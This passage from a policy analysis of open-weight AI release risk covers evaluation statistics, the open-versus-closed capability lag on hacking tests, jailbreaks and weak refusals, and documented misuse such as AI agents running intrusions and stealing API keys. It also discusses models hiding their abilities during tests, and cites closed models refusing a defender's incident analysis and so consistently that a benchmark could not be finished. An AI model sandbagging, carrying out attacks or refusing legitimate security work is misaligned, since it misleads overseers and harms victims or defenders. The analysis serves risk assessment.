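It runs from about −8 to +12, so the new model could be somewhat worse than the old one or a lot better. A developer can truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the test has not ruled out an increase of 12 points.

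An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the developer chooses the largest difference it would consider immaterial, say 5 points. The developer may claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. For a release decision, only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that the new model might be more dangerous.

If the observed gap stayed at 2 points, the developer would need about 2,130 questions per model to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5 points. But the observed gap varies by chance, so the developer would need about 4,400 questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the real gap is 2 points. If the models were really equal, about 1,600 would be enough for the same chance of passing.

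Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. Many questions are easy for both models or too hard for both, so they don't help determine which is better. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of the questions, and the observed gap is still 2 points, about 850 shared questions are enough.

Some of the biology tests for gpt-oss were much smaller than that. The SecureBio tests for which Wallace and colleagues report a size had 70, 101 and 200 questions, and TroubleshootingBench had 52. With 52 questions per model and scores near 50 percent, the interval extends nearly 20 points either side of the observed gap, though comparing the two models' answers question by question would narrow it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that random noise makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable.

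TroubleshootingBench is also where gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over the other open models, both before and after the malicious fine-tuning. The benchmark has so few questions that a significant lead is unlikely to be tiny. The other models had no browser, which may explain part of the lead, but the result fits poorly with a claim that gpt-oss added almost nothing.

A thousand easy questions about textbook biology would give a narrow interval, but the score would hardly matter. The developer also has to justify the 5-point limit, and nobody has established how much a given rise in a test score increases the chance of an attack. Until someone does, a developer could at least publish its limit before testing, so that it can't pick one afterwards that the model happens to meet.

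### What a worst-case test can miss

Tools built after release may make the same weights more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with fairly basic software and acknowledge that better setups, such as dividing a task among several copies of a model, could raise its scores. It failed at hacking tasks largely because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, which better software might correct. Zhang also cites UK AI Security Institute research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text.

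OpenAI did try several easy improvements, including having the model choose among several possible next steps, and none raised the model's score on the hacking challenges by more than four percentage points. Defenders of the release can also argue that new tools will help rival models too, so the risk that gpt-oss adds may shrink even as its abilities grow. That argument supports a claim about marginal risk, but a developer who claims that the model will stay below a fixed level of danger would still need to leave a margin for future tools and repeat the tests as they appear.

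Some attackers may have more resources than the testers. OpenAI's training methods are probably better than any criminal group's, which partly offsets this, but they can't fully make up for missing data. The hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though they accept that doing so might make it more capable. OpenAI also left estimates of the attack's cost for later, so readers can't compare its effort with the seven-figure budget it assumed.

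A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Training that rewards success makes this less likely, because a model that holds back gets less reward. But if the model holds back every time, there are no successes to reward. Training it to imitate correct solutions avoids this problem. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's hacking solutions and saw no improvement, which is modest evidence that gpt-oss was not hiding much skill. Apollo Research checked whether Inkling recognised tests, but Thinking Machines' summary does not report the result separately.

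The hardest weakness to fix is that the developer judges its own product. It chooses the attack, the comparison models and the threshold, and it usually wants to release the model. One practical reason the developer runs the test is that, before release, nobody else has the weights or knows the training system as well. Once the weights are public, other researchers can repeat the attack and embarrass a developer that did it badly. That risk gives developers a reason to be careful, but the release can't be undone. Independent attacks before release would be a better check, especially if the testers saw the threshold before anyone knew the scores.

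### How the choice of attacker changes the result

Zhang's taxonomy of June 2026 describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Citing OpenAI's study, Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the band from $1 million to $10 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the worst known case, spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. OpenAI's assumed budget is therefore larger than that of almost every terrorist cell but smaller than Aum Shinrikyo's.

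One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has less than $1,000 and can use a university laboratory for several months. He already knows the basic science, so a model's score on factual questions is a poor measure of how much it would help him. He would benefit more from help with planning and troubleshooting experiments. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the expert benchmark at finding errors in procedures, which is somewhat reassuring in his case. A novice might learn more from its factual answers but be less able to rescue a failed experiment. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, so a model below it could still be useful to the graduate.

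Zhang's other example is a group of five criminals with rented equipment, a budget of $50,000 to $1 million, and at most a week to make money. They have technical skill but know little about their target, so a test should measure how quickly a model helps them research it. Zhang asks whether a test that allows 5 tries or 100 better matches an attacker's resources.

OpenAI's estimate of 367 tries shows how much this matters. The criminals probably couldn't make hundreds of attempts against a company's live network without someone noticing. A well-funded team searching published software for flaws on its own machines could make them in private. Wallace and colleagues draw the same distinction. So the same model, with the same chance of success per try, might pass a test designed around the criminals but fail one designed around the team.

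The graduate could never afford fine-tuning like OpenAI's, but he might benefit from fine-tuning done by someone else, even someone with good intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then shares the weights. OpenAI had placed this case outside the review. A test designed around the graduate should therefore measure how much a model modified by such a company would help someone with his skills and budget.

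## Independent comparisons of open and closed models

OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with others on tests they chose themselves. Government institutes and research groups, which have no product of their own to release, also compare open-weight models with closed ones. They often report an open-weight lag, the time open models take to match closed ones. If an open model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

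The most capable models for hacking have so far been closed. The time open models take to catch up is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download an equally capable model and run it without a hosting company's filters and account checks. A company with access to the best closed model can use that time to find and repair flaws in its software, but a five-month lag helps little if the company takes a year to install repairs.

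### Two open models on British hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the lag between open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they were released.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. The tasks range from ones that need only a technical background to ones that usually take someone with at least ten years' experience in security. The models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which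 was released five months earlier.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

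AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. This summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the range must be more than seven months. GLM-5.2's lag on the range is also within the earlier span of six to ten months, so the evidence that the gap has shrunk comes mainly from the narrow tasks.

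AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a hacking skill or couldn't keep to a long plan. Clark suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the pattern has some independent support. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks. The shorter lag on narrow tasks is probably the better guide to what a model could do for a skilled attacker who can plan the operation himself. The ranges are more useful for judging what it could do for someone who leaves everything to it.

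AISI made no special effort to draw out the most each model could do, and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly. The lag may also shrink after release as attackers improve the downloaded model.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness on tasks where repeated attempts help.

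### Why estimates of the lag differ

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the general gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap is slightly wider than the three months Epoch estimated in October 2025, whereas AISI found a narrower gap than before.

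Both can be right, because an open model can nearly match closed models in one subject and trail badly in another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, Kimi scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. An index that includes many general-knowledge exams will tend to show a shorter lag than hacking tests alone.

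Public benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability, since their questions may be in its training data. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming benchmark. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but across all subjects it was level only with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that an earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall.

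Evaluators also disagree about how far behind the same model is in the same subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied a hacking-only version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August 2026. NIST estimated that the model was around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

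| Source | Open model | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking, narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking, simulated network | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | About 6 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | All subjects | About 8 |
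| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January 2026 | All subjects | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| The Straits Times, on NIST's estimate | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |

A developer could pick the longest of these figures to show that its model is far behind, or the shortest to advertise it. Anyone who makes a claim about lag therefore needs to name the subject, the kind of task and the closed models in the comparison. None of the figures in the table is specific to biology.

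### What the lag means in practice

A lag in months doesn't show how much less an open model can do. That depends on how fast closed models improve. Suppose the length of hacking task that the best closed models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4.7 months. For a lag of L months, the closed models then handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/4.7).

This gives a factor of 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for a lag of seven. If the best closed models could complete a 20-hour task, open ones could complete a task of roughly 7 to 11 hours.

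With a doubling time of three months, the same lags would give factors of 2.5 and 5. The doubling time may be shortening in this way, because closed models have recently improved faster than a steady trend would predict. AISI counted the advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 among the largest it had seen, and warned that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

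A bigger advance came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI called its findings a floor and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

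When the best closed models improve faster, open models fall further behind in ability, even if the lag in months stays the same. Defenders also have more to prepare for in the same few months. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models will be able to break into a network like Zero Energy by July 2027.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only two hacking tests, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the institutes could run.

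They used the range "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and the hardest step is making it run code of the attacker's choice.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
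| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws where the attack ran the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The decimal scores for ExploitBench come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They apply only to this round of testing, because CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, from two weeks earlier, gave that model 21.4 percent on the same benchmark.

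Partial credit makes Kimi K3 look closer to the leading models than it was. It earned more than 40 percent of their score but never achieved the outcome that matters most to an attacker. It failed all 41 times, so its true success rate on similar flaws is probably below 7 percent (95 percent confidence).

The result on the range is more worrying, because Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

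One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run, though Kimi K3's price may differ. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert the owner.

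Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, in April 2026. An open-weight model completed it about three months later, a shorter lag than any in the earlier table. The closed models were still much more reliable, so an open model can succeed for the first time long before it succeeds as often as closed models do. That first success also matters to defenders, because one working attack may be enough.

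Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may come from its training data, according to The Decoder. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about attacks. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. But the explanation is still a guess, and a developer can make up for the missing material by training its model on hacking directly.

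### GLM-5.3 and the tests since September

Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in the company's own results, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular's tests, reported in October, put GLM-5.3 much further behind. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests with somewhat different scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, found a much smaller gap when it tested how well models write attacks on software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in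 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent.

Memorization may explain part of the disagreement. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in open-source programs, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Irregular hadn't forbidden this in that test, but relying on recalled code makes the score a poor guide to how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Any benchmark of known flaws, including CyberGym, could have the same problem.

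Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test for which the Israeli security company A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws per run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, as did Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference is about one flaw per application. V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models.

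These results suggest that open models' lag behind closed ones may already be close to zero for finding ordinary flaws in web applications, but they don't show that open models have caught up in general. All the models worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, which may have done some of the planning that is hard for open models, and the five closed models included none from Anthropic. The lag is longest for attacks that require many dependent steps.

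### Refusals and controls

The lag reflects only what models can do. In their capability tests, AISI and CAISI turned off the filters around the closed models to measure the models' full ability, but the public uses those models with the filters on.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology, but the hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is uncertain because that model's score is incomplete.

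CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks did little to change that. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing exploits step by step. An attacker can therefore often avoid a refusal by not mentioning what the exploit is for. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

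Safeguards on closed models also fail, although developers can repair them. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on almost any request) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a lag can justify

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company published a programming model's weights because its tests found no serious risks beyond those "present in the current AI ecosystem". The strength of that reasoning depends partly on whether the ecosystem includes closed models, and on how well their controls work.

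Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model without its safeguards would succeed at 60 of 100 attempted attacks, and an open model at 30. If the closed model's controls block 90 percent of the attacks, an attacker using it succeeds 6 times. Publishing the open model raises that to 30, even though it is only half as capable. If the controls block just 20 percent, the attacker succeeds 48 times with the closed model and gains little from the open one. The open model is more useful to the attacker whenever the controls block more than half of the attacks. As closed developers get better at preventing misuse, an open model's lower capability therefore becomes a weaker reason to think that releasing it adds little risk.

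If attackers can already get what they want from closed models, an open model's lag behind those models is good evidence that its release adds little risk. Otherwise, the fairer comparison is with the best open-weight model already available. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Its release therefore increased what anyone could do without supervision.

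How far a model trails the best closed models also doesn't show whether it is safe in absolute terms. If the best closed model could help a novice cause a catastrophe, a model from four months earlier might be able to as well. Suppose a regulator let developers publish any model that trailed the best closed ones by at least seven months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that publishable models could complete would grow almost sixfold every year, whether or not defences had improved.

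## Trials with people and records of use after release

The tests described so far mostly measure what a model can do by itself. The harm from a release also depends on how much the model helps people, how many of them attempt something dangerous and how often they succeed. Researchers can measure how much a model helps in controlled trials, where volunteers try the same task with and without AI. To estimate attempts and successes, they must rely on records of what people did with a model after its release.

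### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

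Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

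The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. These are closed models, but someone with an equally capable open model would have had much the same help. Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by four months on average, so open models probably reached this general level around the end of 2025.

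The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing the cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Nine successes are too few to provide much reassurance. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need about 320 people in each group.

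AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for assembling them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

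After the trial, the team pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the success rate by a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half, though the team put the chance of some improvement at 85.5 percent. For the three central tasks together, the team's direct estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for three tasks in a row would wrongly give almost 2.9.

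These results don't show whether the models were dangerous or safe. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, but it also extends well beyond a 1.5-fold increase, so a developer who had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to that size couldn't claim to have met the limit.

The trial's results are even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available with only about a quarter of the sessions left, and nobody had fine-tuned any of the models for dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors with DNA sequences, which were one of the models' main weaknesses in the trial. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help.

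However, the trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not require them to combine the separate tasks into one project. Zhang's example of a radicalised microbiology graduate differs in another way, because he could spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate the worst that AI could make possible.

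### Hackers who chose DeepSeek

The evidence of real misuse is strongest for hacking. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX, a tool that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese when the agents reached a decision.

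CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told another outlet that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes cases it held with only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike also said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The methods were familiar, so AI seems mainly to have let the group attack more targets at once.

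CrowdStrike's findings, as Help Net Security reports them, don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's model itself or used a hosted service. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek and other companies also host them. If the group used a hosted service, the host could have detected the attacks and closed the account.

Evidence from a different ARTEX campaign suggests that the attackers used hosted models. Amazon found that they had spent about a month stealing API keys, which are credentials that let software use a hosted model. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents checked the stolen keys and pooled them to pay for more model use. The attackers would not have needed the keys to run a downloaded model.

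The attackers could also have used closed models such as Claude and GPT, which ARTEX can connect to. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes an FBI alert of 13 November 2026, which said that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable, fairly cheap and had no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing. A closed model with the same price and equally weak refusals might have served the attackers just as well.

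Open weights could still have helped Vapor Panda indirectly. Ding and Anderson explain in Bloomberg that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and change their settings. Other companies can also host the models, so an attacker whom DeepSeek bans may find another provider. These are good reasons to expect open weights to help attackers, but they don't establish how much the weights helped Vapor Panda.

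Other cases are just as hard to interpret. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI. It could not always identify the model, and one group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 had not yet recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, which the firm thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The most capable open model therefore may not be the one attackers use most.

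In an earlier case, from July 2025, Ukrainian investigators found that the LameHug malware relied on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write its commands. But Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* describes how the malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosting service. Hugging Face could have blocked the malware's requests if it had recognised them.

ARTEX shows that a takedown can achieve little once people have copies. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October because of misuse, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later.

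### Terrorism and altered models

Most evidence about terrorism comes from tests of whether models comply with requests for help. In a July 2026 pilot, testers graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to requests for help with terrorist activity. Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Two of the models were copies of open-weight models that third parties had altered to remove refusals, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

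The two safest models in the pilot were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which has open weights. A developer can therefore train an open model to refuse well, but other people can remove those refusals, as the laboratory tampering tests showed. The pilot also shows that altered copies are easy to find, but not how often terrorists use them.

One count of actual plots and attacks lists more than 30 in which AI gave operational help. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count combines open and closed models and doesn't show how many of the plots would have failed without AI, so it can't be used to estimate the harm that open weights caused.

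### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Open weights made a clearer difference with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the American company Runway published in October 2022. During 2023, child-protection researchers reported that people were using Stable Diffusion models to make sexual images of children. That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that the generator's developers had used for training images.

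People could run the generator on a home computer, switch off its safety filter, fine-tune it for this purpose and share the result. A hosted service could have blocked requests, reported users and replaced the model as soon as the problem was discovered. Stability AI, which had helped develop the model, filtered explicit images out of the training data for the next version, but users who preferred version 1.5 kept it. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, almost two years after publication, but copies stayed available elsewhere.

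Removing illegal images from the training data might not have prevented the abuse, because a model that has learned to depict both children and adult nudity may be able to combine them. The developers could have tested for this before release, while they could still change the model.

### A defender with an open model

The best-documented benefit of open weights comes from the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, when closed models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack. The analysis involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which triggered the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

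In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. The team used the model to help examine more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstruct the order of events and identify which credentials the attacker had touched. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face was already doing this work with open models when OpenAI's team contacted it.

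Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. The time saved is a real benefit, but it wasn't carefully measured. Hugging Face made the estimate itself, without a comparison team, and its business is built largely on open models. The saving came from using AI to analyse the logs, so a closed model that didn't refuse the task might have been just as fast.

The open model had two advantages. It did the work without refusing, which a closed developer could match by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals, if the developer approved those teams before an emergency. Running it also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data on Hugging Face's own machines, which vetted access to a hosted model wouldn't have done.

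Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Amodei also disputed the July letter's claim that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers. One investigation isn't enough to show which side they help more.

A controlled trial could at least measure the benefit to defenders. Researchers could give security teams records of the same past intrusion and assign each team an open model, a closed model with its usual safeguards, or no AI. They could compare how quickly and accurately each team worked out what the attacker had done. This would be much cheaper and safer than the biology trial, and researchers could also measure how quickly the same teams repair flaws.

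### Why a lack of reported harm proves little

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 deployments of an open model and learn of no serious misuse. If each deployment has a chance p of leading to an incident, and the researchers would notice every incident, their chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^1000.

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent.

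But if they notice only a fraction d of incidents, their chance of seeing none becomes (1 − d × p)^1000. The upper limit on the incident rate rises quickly as d falls.

| Share of incidents noticed | Upper limit on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| 1 in 5 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 3 in 1,000 | Almost 100% |

In the last row, the researchers can learn almost nothing from the absence of reports. Even the first row is only mildly reassuring for a popular model, because an incident rate of 0.3 percent across a million deployments would mean 3,000 incidents.

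Nobody knows what share of open-model misuse is discovered. Some of the known cases emerged only because attackers were careless, and more careful attackers would not have been found this way. NDTV reports that researchers learned of one hacking business from thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. Early in November, researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, and NDTV Profit reports that the actual number of installations was probably far higher.

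Even a victim who detects an attack may not know which model was behind it. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that Hugging Face had a record of thousands of actions but couldn't tell at first whether it was facing a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The models turned out to be closed ones that OpenAI was testing.

A rise in recorded attacks can also mislead, because it may partly reflect better detection. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over, according to The Vanguard USA. Attacks may have become more common, but investigators had also learned what traces ARTEX leaves. The NTIA's proposal to monitor open models before restricting them can work only if somebody measures how much the monitors miss.

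### Tracking copies and counting incidents

Sites that share models could keep better records of altered copies, including the original model, what the uploader changed and whether the copy still refuses harmful requests. They could also publish download counts for copies advertised as never refusing, and look for related copies when they remove one. These records wouldn't cover private copies, and some uploaders would lie, so researchers also need ways to recognise an altered model from its weights or answers.

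Companies that run open models for customers can see much more than sites that only distribute the files. They know which model a customer uses and can investigate suspicious requests, as Hugging Face could have done with LameHug. If they shared details of banned customers with each other, an attacker would find it harder to switch to another company. But customers would lose some privacy, and none of this would affect people who run models on their own machines.

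Incident reports need more detail as well. The OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of a CrowdStrike report about many different attacks. Someone who counted it as one incident would learn little about how often attacks happen or whether open weights contributed. A report should name the model and version, say whether it was hosted or downloaded and whether anyone had altered it, and describe what the attacker achieved. Investigators should record what they don't know rather than guess.

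With good reports, researchers could estimate how many incidents everyone missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one security company records 60 intrusions using open models and another records 50, with 10 on both lists. The first company caught 10 of the second's 50 cases, or a fifth. If it also caught a fifth of all the others, the total would be

60 × 50 / 10 = 300.

Together the companies have recorded 100 separate intrusions, so this estimate would mean they missed 200. The method assumes that each company's chance of catching an intrusion doesn't depend on whether the other caught it. If both mostly catch careless attackers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

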